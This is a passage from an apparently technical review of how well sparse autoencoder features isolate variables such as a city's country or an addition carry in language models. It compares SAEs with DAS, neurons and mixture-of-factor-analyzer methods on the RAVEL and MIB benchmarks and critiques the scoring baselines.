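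Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. They kept 2,800 entities and the prompt templates on which the model was most accurate. On this selection, it answered correctly 94–97% of the time, depending on the type of entity. Without this step, a method could fail simply because the model couldn't give the correct answer to begin with.

They also divided the data in two ways. The Entity split puts half of the entities in the training set and a quarter each in the development and test sets, with the same prompt templates in all three. It tests whether a country feature found with some cities also works for others. The Context split divides the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities in all three sets, so a method that had memorised every city could still do well on it.

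Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at layer 7 and found that attributes were easier to read on the Context split than for new cities. On the Context split, the probes were at least 99% accurate for every attribute. For new cities, they were 96% accurate for continent, 78% for country and only 18% for latitude.

### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

In the earlier example of swapping a continent feature from Tokyo into Paris, RAVEL replaces the feature's value at the last token of "Paris" with its value at the last token of "Tokyo".

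| Prompt | Normal answer | Required answer after the swap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Asia | Cause |
| People in Paris speak | French | French | Iso |
| Paris is in the country of | France | France | Iso |

Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. Iso is the share that leave another attribute at the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes of that entity type. The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

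Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Huang and colleagues average this over the attributes of each type and then over the five types. In the last row of the example, the model has to place Paris in Asia and in France at once, so a perfect score may be impossible even for a perfect method. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and if nobody can separate two attributes, they treat that as a finding about how the model stores knowledge.

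A method has to score well above 50 to show that it separates attributes, because interventions that don't separate them can score about 50. An intervention that swaps nothing gets an Iso score equal to the model's normal accuracy, about 95% on average, and a Cause score of zero, apart from the pairs in which the base and source happen to have the same value. It should therefore score about 48 overall, or more if many pairs share a value. An intervention that transferred the whole entity perfectly would have the opposite scores and also end up near 50.

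### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues compared eight kinds of intervention on the residual stream at the entity's last token, at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types.

| Method | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector swap | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
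| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Masked neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The whole-vector swap scores below 50, so it evidently does not transfer the whole entity. This is probably because many names span several tokens and the swap replaces only the last token's activation, which leaves the model to answer from a mixture of two names.

The SAE does better than the whole-vector swap, but its scores are about what swapping nothing should give. The separate Cause and Iso scores explain how it got there. These are some of them for the Entity split:

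| Attribute | SAE: Cause | SAE: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| City's country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| City's language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Verb's definition | 3.5 | 93.4 | 6.5 | 97.6 |
| Verb's past tense | 87.3 | 15.4 | 1.2 | 88.4 |

The latents chosen for a city's language had almost no effect, so the city's other attributes stayed the same. Those chosen for a verb's past tense changed nearly everything about the verb. Both failures give a Disentangle score near 50, and an average over many attributes hides the difference between them. Only the country attribute, with a score of 55, shows some separation.

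The results for a laureate's gender look better, with a Cause score of 63.7 and an Iso score of 71.3. However, most Nobel laureates are men, and a swap between two men passes the Cause test without changing anything.

The probe results show that an attribute can be easy to detect but hard to change without affecting the others. Under the Context split, ordinary linear probes could read almost every attribute perfectly, but swapping the subspace that the adversarial probe found scored only 50.9. For cities, the SAE scored slightly higher than the adversarial probe, with 52.8 against 48.9 on the Entity split and 50.4 against 48.5 on the Context split.

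### Training for isolation

Multi-task DAS adds a term to the plain DAS loss for each attribute that should stay the same. For the continent of a city, the loss is

L = C(continent) + ⅕ [I(country) + I(language) + I(latitude) + I(longitude) + I(time zone)]

C(continent) is the cross-entropy between the model's output after the swap and the source's continent. Each I term is the cross-entropy between that output and the base's value for that attribute. Dividing the I terms by the number of other attributes gives isolation as a whole the same weight as control, as in the Disentangle score.

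The extra terms raised the scores of DAS by 3.6 points on the Entity split and 8.3 on the Context split, and those of masked neurons by 1.5 and 4.1 points. For new cities, the isolation score (Iso) rose from 51.3 with plain DAS to 89.8 with the multi-task version, while the control score (Cause) fell from 73.0 to 57.1.

Choosing the feature's size involves the same trade-off. With every method, swapping more dimensions generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score. Multi-task DAS achieved high Disentangle scores while swapping only about 4% of the dimensions.

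On unseen verbs, multi-task DAS failed in the same way as the SAE on languages. Its average Cause score was 8.8 and its average Iso score was 90.2, so it left the verbs mostly unchanged. Its Disentangle score was slightly lower than plain DAS's. Every verb has its own past tense, so a past-tense feature would have to encode forms that never occurred in training. The verb's identity also determines both its past tense and its singular, and the model may not store them separately.

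### Attributes that no method separates

Huang and colleagues checked how often a swap aimed at one city attribute changed each of the others. With plain DAS, the continent and time zone were entangled with all the other attributes, and swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62% of the time. This is partly because many time zone names include the continent, as in "Europe/Moscow", so changing a city's continent to Asia without changing its time zone would make the model's answers contradictory.

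The multi-task loss removed much of this entanglement, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Language and continent could be separated. The two difficult pairs were hard for all five supervised methods, even though the methods have different objectives and find different features. This agreement suggests that the difficulty lies in the model or in the facts themselves, so it would be unfair to blame an SAE for failing on the same pairs.

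How well an attribute can be isolated also depends on the layer. For the country feature, multi-task DAS had a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onwards, but its Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. An SAE trained at an early layer could therefore contain a good country latent and still fail to isolate the country, because the model has not yet separated it from the other attributes.

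### The SAE in the first RAVEL experiment

The low SAE score in this experiment is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because the SAE was small and specialised. For each entity type, Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set. They used the activations at the place where they planned to intervene, which gave about six activations per latent in each pass through the data. They report that a pass took around 100 seconds on one graphics card, which made the SAE the method that needed the least compute to train.

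The selection of latents also put the SAE at a disadvantage, because the sparse linear classifier picks latents that predict the attribute, whether or not the model uses them. DAS and the masked-neuron method were trained on the effects of interventions, which is what the test measures. The SAE was also the only method with a reconstruction error that could lower its score.

### Forty cities in GPT-2 Small

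Chaudhary and Geiger removed two of these limitations by testing public SAEs trained on large amounts of general text and by choosing latents with a binary mask learned from interventions. The task was to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse.

GPT-2 Small has much less factual knowledge than Llama2-7B, so five worked examples came before each question. The dataset includes only cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent the model predicts correctly. This left 40 cities, which make 1,600 base-source pairs for each of the two targets. Training used 70% of the interventions and testing used 20%. The split was random, so the same cities occur in both.

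They compared four SAEs. OpenAI's is a top-k SAE, and Joseph Bloom's has the original design. The other two come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Both have an extra loss term for how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and one of them also has a term for changes in the later layers. Chaudhary and Geiger applied the same kind of mask to neurons, as a baseline, and to dimensions learned with DAS, as an upper reference. At layer 1, the results in percent were:

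| Features | Country target: country changes | Continent stays | Score | Continent target: continent changes | Country stays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 48 | 97 | 72 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 96 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 49 | 97 | 73 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 37 | 52 | 45 |
| Apollo SAE, output term | 84 | 24 | 54 | 24 | 81 | 52 |
| Apollo SAE, both terms | 86 | 33 | 59 | 32 | 82 | 57 |

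At layer 5, neurons scored 72–73, DAS 94–96, the OpenAI SAE 70, the Bloom SAE 62–64 and the Apollo SAEs 39–44. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the SAEs struggle to reach the neuron baseline and that none come close to DAS. Only the OpenAI SAE roughly matched the neurons across the layers.

Some of the low scores come from reconstruction error. At layer 1, replacing the activation with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction, without any swap, reduced the model's accuracy to about half.

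### Nearly everything or nearly nothing

The neuron baseline hardly separates the two attributes, if at all, despite a respectable score of 71–72. At layer 1, the mask for the country swaps 89% of the neurons. The country then changes as it should in 96% of cases, but the continent, which should stay the same, does so in only 46%. The mask for the continent swaps 12% of the neurons. The country then stays the same as it should in 97% of cases, but the continent changes to the required answer in only 48%.

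An intervention can achieve a score of this kind without separating the attributes. Let q be the percentage of pairs in which both cities are on the same continent. For these pairs, "change the continent" and "keep the continent" have the same right answer. Consider two interventions that involve no choice of neurons, assuming the model otherwise answers perfectly.

- With the country as the target, swap everything. The country is always right, and the continent is right only when the two cities share one. The score is (100 + q)/2.
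- With the continent as the target, swap nothing. The country is always right, and the continent is again right only when the cities share one. The score is also (100 + q)/2.

Swapping nothing for the country or everything for the continent would score lower, because two cities share a country less often than they share a continent. A mask that cannot separate the attributes therefore scores best by swapping nearly everything for the country and nearly nothing for the continent, and the neuron masks are close to that. If q were 46%, this strategy would score 73, about the same as the neurons.

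Whether q is that high depends on how many of the 40 cities are on each continent, which Chaudhary and Geiger do not report. With 24 cities in Europe, 12 in Asia and 4 in North America, q would be 46%. With ten on each of four continents, q would be 25%, the trivial score would be 62.5, and the neuron masks would be doing something useful. The results suggest a high q, because the accuracy on the continent is always between 46% and 53% for neurons and for the OpenAI SAE, with either target and at either layer. A fixed proportion of easy pairs would explain why such different interventions give nearly the same number. Chaudhary and Geiger plot a baseline that swaps nothing, but leave it out of their tables and do not discuss it.

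The proportion of dimensions swapped is not enough to show whether a method can change one attribute without changing the other. DAS swaps 76% of its rotated dimensions for the country and 21% for the continent, a similar imbalance, and still gets both attributes right more than 90% of the time. The dimensions it leaves alone when changing the country must therefore carry enough information to preserve the continent, whereas the 11% of neurons that the country mask leaves alone do not.

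The OpenAI SAE's mask for country swaps about 70% of the active latents, and its mask for continent swaps about a third. These masks are less extreme than the neuron masks, but the accuracies are almost the same. The SAE seems to succeed on the easy pairs and fail on most of the others. The SAE's lead over the neurons at layer 1 is only one or two points, which is too small to matter with about 320 test interventions per target. Matching the neurons therefore doesn't show that either set of features separates country from continent, and only the gap between the SAE and DAS is informative.

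The DAS reference score may also be too high. An activation in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the experiment has only 40 cities, all of which can occur in training, so a learned rotation has a lot of freedom to fit those particular cities. RAVEL's Entity split guards against this by testing on new entities. Multi-task DAS scored well below 94 on that split, although on a different model and with more attributes. The GPT-2 result shows that some subspaces separate the attributes for these cities, but it doesn't show whether the model has general features for country and continent.

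### RAVEL in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger comparison in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents each, on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, compared with 100,000 sentences for each SAE in the first RAVEL experiment.

Their version of RAVEL uses only cities (with country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (with country of birth, field and gender). It drops the original's latitude and longitude, one of the pairs that no method could separate, and the time zones whose names contain the continent, but it keeps country and language.

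The procedure also differs in several ways:

1. Keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate.
2. Train a binary mask over the latents on 7,000 interventions. In half of them the target attribute should change, and in the other half a different attribute should stay the same.
3. Encode the last token of the base and source entities with the SAE, and copy the masked latents from source to base.
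4. Decode the result, put it back into the model without the base's reconstruction error, and score the answers on 3,000 other interventions.

Karvonen and colleagues tried adding the reconstruction error back, but this reduced the Cause score and often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02, perhaps because the error holds part of the base's value. Without the error, the score depends partly on how well the SAE reconstructs the activation.

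Multi-task DAS trained together with a mask served as an upper reference and reached a Disentangle score of 0.87. It was trained for ten passes through the data, compared with two for the SAE masks, because it has more parameters to learn. The extra training may therefore account for a small part of the gap between an SAE's score and 0.87.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at the usual sparsity levels, about 40–200 active latents. A Matryoshka SAE learns several nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must reconstruct the activation on their own. This helps keep some latents general instead of splitting them into many specific ones. SAEs of the original design did worst. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than top-k SAEs with the same number of active latents, so better reconstruction alone does not ensure better separation of attributes.

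These comparisons rank the designs, but they don't show how much the learned dictionary contributes. In Korznikov and colleagues' RAVEL-based test, SAEs with random or barely trained parts did about as well as normal ones. Apparently, a trained mask can find useful combinations in a large dictionary even when training has hardly changed the dictionary's directions. A good SAEBench score may therefore be due in large part to the mask.

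### How many latents have to be active

RAVEL scores favoured SAEs with more than 400 latents active at a time, which Karvonen and colleagues did not expect because researchers normally use between 20 and 200. They suggest that when few latents can be active, each has to combine several concepts, which makes the concepts harder to separate. Reconstruction could also play a part, because an SAE with more active latents reproduces the activation more accurately, and this test feeds any reconstruction error directly into the model.

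A later experiment supports this. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) proposed an SAE that activates more latents for complex text than for simple text. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they report a Disentangle score of 0.62 for it, with a Cause score of 0.60 and an Iso score of 0.65. Top-k and Matryoshka SAEs with similar numbers of active latents scored substantially lower. Some other SAEs scored 0.62 or higher, but only with more than 1,000 latents active at a time. One of these was P-anneal, which makes its sparsity penalty stricter during training.

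Yao and colleagues trained all the SAEs in this comparison on 250,000 activations, 2,000 times fewer than in SAEBench. Each activation came from the last token of a long passage, whereas RAVEL interventions change activations at an entity's name. An SAE with so little relevant training may need many active latents because its individual directions are poor, and the ranking could change with more data. The scores are also modest. If swapping nothing scores about 0.5 here, as in SAEBench, then 0.62 is about a third of the way from there to SAEBench's upper reference of 0.87.

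Gemma-2-2B's activations have a little more than 2,000 dimensions. An SAE with over 1,000 latents active at once uses about half that many numbers to describe an activation, so a person would have little chance of reading the description one latent at a time.

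## Locating causal variables across several tasks

RAVEL tests knowledge that the model must have learned during training, such as the fact that Paris is in France. Language models also compute variables from the prompt, for example when they add two numbers or work out which option in a multiple-choice question is right. MIB's causal variable track includes both kinds of variable and scores every method on them in the same way.

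Mueller and colleagues conclude from the track's results that DAS performs best and that SAE latents are no better than neurons. Their tables mostly support both claims, with some exceptions, but a few of the scores are poor evidence about any method.

### A causal model for each task

The causal models that supply MIB's predicted answers are very small.

| Task | Variables | Rule for the output |
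|---|---|---|
| City facts from RAVEL | Country, continent, language | Give the attribute that the prompt asks about |
| Two-digit addition | The carry from the ones column | Add the carry to the two tens digits |
| Multiple choice | Position of the right answer, answer token | Give the letter at that position |

The multiple-choice questions are about the colours of objects, and the prompt contains the information needed to answer them. For example, one prompt contains the statement that a box is brown, followed by a question about its colour with four options. The task therefore tests whether the model can handle the format rather than whether it knows the answer. MIB also uses ARC, a set of school science questions in the same four-option format, with the same two variables.

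The known circuit for the indirect object task suggests that the variables are the identity and position of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues report no SAE result for this task, so it cannot add to the earlier comparison in GPT-2 Small.

MIB uses a model for a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the task's prompts correctly. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a few for Qwen-2.5-0.5B.

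### Pairs that tell two variables apart

A swap is informative only if different hypotheses predict different outputs. In a multiple-choice question, the position of the right answer and the answer token are easy to confuse, because one determines the other. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, so the model normally answers "D". The predictions for three possible source prompts are:

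| Source prompt | Output if the position moves | Output if the answer token moves |
|---|---|---|
| Options A–D, first is right | A | A |
| Options Q–T, fourth is right | D | T |
| Options Q–T, first is right | A | Q |

With the source in the top row, swapping a feature for the position or a feature for the answer token would give "A", so we could not tell which one we had found. With the source in the bottom row, swapping a feature for the position would still give "A", but swapping a feature for the answer token, or one that carried over the whole answer, would give "Q". A swap with no effect would give "D". The output can therefore be "A" only if the swap changes the position and the model outputs the base prompt's letter at the new position.

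### Carrying the one

The carry works the same way. Take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source.

1. In the base, the ones digits add up to 12. The causal model writes 2, sets the carry to 1, and gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the tens digit. The answer is 42.
2. In the source, the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0. The answer is 77.
3. With the source's carry in the base, the ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The predicted output is 32.

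This is the wrong answer to the base sum, and it isn't the answer to the source sum either. The model can't produce it by copying a finished answer from one run to the other. Other outputs would point to other features:

| Output after the swap | What the feature seems to carry |
|---|---|
| 42 | Nothing the model uses |
| 77 | The whole answer |
| 72 | The tens digit of the answer |
| 47 | The ones digit of the answer |
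| 32 | The carry |

Pairs with the same carry are less useful. If the source were 18 + 36, its carry would also be 1 and the predicted output would be 42, which the model already gives without the swap. Such a pair can show that a swap does damage, but not that the feature encodes the carry.

### How the score works

MIB scores every method by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the language model gives the answer the causal model predicts. For the city facts, this number combines what RAVEL scores separately as Cause and Iso.

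MIB repeats the experiment at many layers and reports both the mean score across layers and the score at the best layer. The mean favours methods that find the variable at many layers. It also depends on how many layers hold the variable, so it is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute score. The best-layer score shows how well a method can do where the variable is present. However, at some layers a method may succeed without separating the variable from other information. If a token's activation holds only the finished answer, swapping the entire activation works perfectly.

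Mueller and colleagues used public SAEs, LlamaScope for Llama-3.1 and Google DeepMind's GemmaScope for Gemma-2. They chose latents with the same kind of binary mask they applied to neurons and principal components. They did not tune exhaustively, so the scores may understate how well these SAEs can perform.

### The results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the MIB baselines next to the entries to a later competition. The table gives the mean over layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

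| Model and variable | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked principal components | Masked SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Gemma-2, country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Gemma-2, language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Gemma-2, answer position | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
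| Gemma-2, answer token | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Gemma-2, carry | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Llama-3.1, country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Llama-3.1, language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Llama-3.1, answer position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
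| Llama-3.1, answer token | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Llama-3.1, carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The claim that SAE latents are no better than neurons holds for the means in all twelve rows, with neurons leading by 1 to 12 points, about 5 on average. At the best layer, the SAE leads by one point in three rows, all for Gemma-2 (continent, language and carry). Each test has about 1,000 examples, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and a one-point lead is no evidence of an advantage.

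DAS has the highest mean in every row except the carry in Gemma-2. It also leads on both multiple-choice variables in Qwen-2.5, for which there are no SAE scores. Its lead is less consistent in the best-layer scores. For the answer token in Gemma-2, swapping the whole vector scores 100 and DAS scores 97. But nothing else has to stay the same at that layer, so this comparison doesn't test how well DAS separates the variable from others.

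The SAE does better than principal components, which are also found without labels. Its mean is higher in ten rows, equal in one and lower in one. The largest differences are for the answer token, with 73 against 57 in Gemma-2 and 80 against 65 in Llama-3.1. At the best layer the advantage disappears, with the SAE ahead in four rows, level in three and behind in five. Training a large sparse dictionary therefore seems to help mainly at layers where the variable is hard to find.

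### How much of the gap each method closes

The raw scores are hard to compare across variables because the whole-vector swap does much better on some than on others. We can instead ask how far a method gets from the whole-vector score towards the DAS score:

share of the gap = (method − whole vector) / (DAS − whole vector)

For the answer position in Gemma-2, masked neurons close (63 − 44)/(77 − 44), or 58%, of the gap between the baseline and DAS, and SAE latents close 21%. For the continent in Gemma-2, neurons close 67% and SAE latents close 59%. Excluding the carry in Gemma-2, where DAS's lead over the baseline is too small to give a meaningful percentage, neurons close 50% to 69% of the gap in every row. SAE latents range from 0% for the country in Gemma-2 to 59% for the continent.

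Neurons are a steady baseline, while the SAE's performance depends heavily on the variable. It comes closest to the neurons on continents and languages. On the variables that the model computes from the prompt, it closes between 16% and 39% of the gap. One plausible reason is that web text has many mentions of cities but few lettered quizzes or two-digit sums, so a general dictionary would learn few latents for them. This doesn't explain the results for country, where the SAE closes only 0% and 27% of the gap even though web text often mentions countries.

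The amount of training data for the mask may also matter. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples, and a mask over a large dictionary has far more parameters to learn than a mask over the neurons. But this can't be the whole explanation, because SAE latents in Llama-3.1 still score 38 against 47 for neurons on the addition task, which has 34,400 training examples. The public and private test sets for the multiple-choice task have only 50 questions each, so differences of a few points on that task are best ignored.

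### When selecting latents is worse than swapping everything

At the best layer, SAE latents score below the whole-vector swap in five of the twelve rows: all four multiple-choice rows and the row for the country variable in Gemma-2. The clearest case is the answer position in Gemma-2, where SAE latents score 65 and the whole-vector swap scores 77.

If no smaller selection of neurons works, a mask can select all of them, which is the same as swapping the whole vector. The same is true of principal components if the mask covers all of them. It is not true of SAE latents, because MIB adds the base input's reconstruction error back after the swap, even when the mask selects every latent. The SAE's lower score could mean that this error contains part of the variable, or that training on so few examples produced a poor mask. The accuracies alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

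### Why the addition scores are hard to read

For the carry in Gemma-2, all five methods have means between 29 and 33. To see what a score like this is worth, suppose the ones digits are random. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 produce a carry, so two unrelated sums have the same carry with probability

0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505

An intervention that changes nothing gives the predicted output when both inputs in a pair have the same carry and fails when the carries differ. It would score about 50% on random pairs, 0% on pairs selected to have different carries, and about 25% on an even mixture of the two. The Gemma-2 means are in this range, so they are best treated as chance results.

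The three masked methods have best-layer scores of 43 and 44, compared with 35 for DAS and the whole vector, possibly only because a mask can learn to select nothing. DAS has to swap a fixed number of dimensions, and the whole-vector swap replaces everything. If swapping nothing scores about 44, that would explain why three different sets of features reach nearly the same score.

The results on this variable are therefore little evidence against the SAE, or against DAS for failing to lead. Gemma-2 may add without a separate carry, or it may keep the carry in a form or place that none of the methods covered. The comparison is more useful in Llama-3.1, where DAS reaches 65 at its best layer, against 58 for neurons, 55 for SAE latents and 45 for the whole vector, although even DAS fails on about a third of the pairs.

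A stricter choice of pairs would make results on the carry easier to interpret. In random sums, the ones digit of the answer partly predicts the carry. If that digit is d, the probability of a carry is (9 − d)/10, which falls from 90% for answers ending in 0 to zero for answers ending in 9, since two single digits can't add up to 19. Guessing from the last digit alone would be right 75% of the time, so a method could find a feature for that digit and seem to have found part of the carry.

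*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes pairs that rule this out. The model works through four-digit problems column by column, and the variable is the carry into the tens or hundreds column. The two problems in a pair differ in this carry but have the same digit in the preceding column of the answer. The carry out of the target column doesn't change, so the predicted output differs from the normal one in exactly one digit. The featurizer is the variant of DAS that learns the size of its subspace. It was trained on 1,024 pairs, tuned on 256 and evaluated on 64. For both versions of the model, the search selected layer 7, just before the model computes the target column. The experiment did not use MIB or include an SAE, but its pairs would suit a test of SAE features.

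### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

MIB has a public leaderboard, and in 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the benchmark for an open competition. To enter the causal variable track, a team had to upload a trained featurizer, its inverse, and a list of the dimensions that carry the variable. The organisers then scored the entry on a private test set. No team entered an SAE, although one would have qualified.

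The track attracted a single team, led by Lea Hirlimann, with two extensions of DAS. One of them adds a small neural network to the step in which DAS mixes the features of the base and the source. If x is the vector at this step, the network computes

g = GeLU(Wᵤx)

x̂ = tanh(W_d g)

The learned matrix Wᵤ maps x to a larger vector and W_d maps it back. GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other entry, which Arad and colleagues call the orthogonal method, leaves out the two matrices and applies only the tanh. These are the scores in Llama-3.1, again with the best layer in brackets:

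| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal with tanh | Non-linear network | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) | 64 (72) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) | 50 (57) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) | 55 (57) |
| Answer position | 77 (91) | No entry | 81 (94) | 58 (65) |
| Answer token | 94 (100) | No entry | 95 (100) | 80 (99) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | No entry | 38 (55) |

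Arad and colleagues are too broad in describing the gains over DAS as significant across tasks and models. The mean score rises by 8 to 12 points for city facts in Llama-3.1, but the gains in the multiple-choice task are between 0 and 4 points in Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. For the carry variable, the orthogonal method scores one point below DAS. The team submitted no results for Gemma-2.

The simpler method does as well as the more complex one on city facts, so the extra network is probably not the source of the improvement. Arad and colleagues also say that the network operates only during training. If so, the gain may come from training that finds a better rotation, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores a city's country in a non-linear form. They still ask for further checks, because a sufficiently expressive featurizer may learn to compute a variable that the model does not use.

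Plain DAS is too low a ceiling for judging SAEs. On the country variable in Llama-3.1, the SAE's mean is 8 points below plain DAS and 20 points below the two newer methods. If those methods find features the model really uses, the shares of the gap calculated earlier overstate how well both SAEs and neurons perform.

### Regions instead of directions

A later result came from an unsupervised method that drops the SAE's assumption of a single global list of directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activation space into regions and gave each region its own small set of directions. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), treats the activations in region k as

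h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z says how far the activation lies along each of them. Training chooses the centres and directions that make the observed activations as probable as possible, without labels. For a new activation, the method computes the probability Rₖ that it belongs to each region and estimates the local coordinates zₖ. The reconstruction is then

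ĥ = Σₖ Rₖ(μₖ + Wₖzₖ)

On MIB, Shafran and colleagues trained a binary mask to choose among the centres and local directions, as others do with SAE latents. They took the other methods' scores from MIB. These seem to be scores from the best layer, and they differ from those in the earlier table by up to about three points.

| Model and variable | MFA | SAE latents | Masked neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
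| Gemma-2, continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, language | 64.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, country | 60.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, answer position | 80.2 | 64.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 81.6 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 67.3 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 62.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, answer position | 70.5 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

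MFA beats the SAE in all eight rows, by 4 to 15 points, and beats the neurons in five of them. It roughly matches DAS on the continent variable. On the answer position, it is 12 points below DAS in Gemma-2 and 21 points below in Llama-3.1. In Llama-3.1, even principal components do better than MFA, scoring 74.3.

To find out which part of the method produces these results, Shafran and colleagues repeated the Gemma-2 tests with a mask that could choose only the centres. The scores for city facts hardly changed, at 86 for the continent, 64 for the language and 59 for the country. Accuracy for the answer position fell from 80 to 39. The region a city's activation falls in seems to carry enough information to change its continent, but the position of the right answer seems to depend on variation within a region. A dictionary of global directions could in principle represent either kind of information,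 though it might need many latents to describe one region.

The comparison with the SAE is uneven. Shafran and colleagues trained the MFA for this test on MIB's training prompts, while the GemmaScope and LlamaScope SAEs were trained on general text. In the indirect object experiments, SAEs trained on the task's own prompts controlled the model far better than SAEs trained on web text, so at least part of the MFA's lead could come from its training data. Shafran and colleagues also scored the MFA on the validation split, whereas the scores they copied for comparison come from MIB's original evaluation. They trained larger MFAs on 100 million activations from The Pile, a general text collection, but used them to study the regions and steer the models' output. Testing those MFAs with the same masks would show how much of the improvement comes from replacing directions with regions.

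## Whether the dictionary or the selection of latents is at fault

A low score for SAE latents can have three causes, each of which predicts different results. The dictionary may lack directions that carry the variable separately from other variables. The directions may exist, but the experimenter picked the wrong latents. Or the SAE may reproduce the activation so poorly that the model loses the relevant knowledge before any swap.

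| Cause | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The model does badly even without a swap | Run the model on the reconstruction alone |
| Wrong latents | Other latents from the same SAE do better | Keep the SAE and change the selection method |
| Missing variable | Every selection fails where DAS succeeds | Keep the selection method and change the dictionary, or limit a working DAS swap to a few latents |

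The causes can overlap. For example, if the SAE leaves part of the variable in the reconstruction error, that part is also missing from the latents.

### Knowledge lost in reconstruction

Chaudhary and Geiger tested reconstruction separately in their experiment on cities in GPT-2 Small. They replaced the activation at the city's name with the SAE's reconstruction, made no swap, and counted how often the model still answered correctly. With the original activations it always did, because they had kept only cities that the model knows. The two numbers in each cell are the percentages of correct answers on the country test's prompts and the continent test's prompts.

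| SAE | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95, 95 | 88, 90 |
| Bloom | 56, 47 | 77, 86 |
| Apollo, output term | 67, 35 | 83, 61 |
| Apollo, both terms | 1, 0 | 84, 76 |

For the OpenAI and Bloom SAEs, these percentages are within 7 points of the accuracy on the country after a swap, at both layers and with both targets. Reconstruction therefore seems to set the limit on accuracy in the country half of the test, which even neurons pass.

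At layer 1, the OpenAI SAE preserves 95% of the model's knowledge, but after a swap the model gives the right continent only about half the time, compared with 93–94% for DAS. Lost knowledge can hardly account for more than about 5 points of that gap, so the rest must come from the dictionary or the selection of latents.

The figures for one Apollo SAE are hard to believe. At layer 1, the SAE with both extra loss terms destroys practically all of the model's knowledge, yet after a swap the model gives the required country in 86% and 82% of cases. These results should be incompatible if the model continued from the same kind of reconstruction in both tests. Chaudhary and Geiger do not explain the discrepancy, so these figures are poor evidence about reconstruction.

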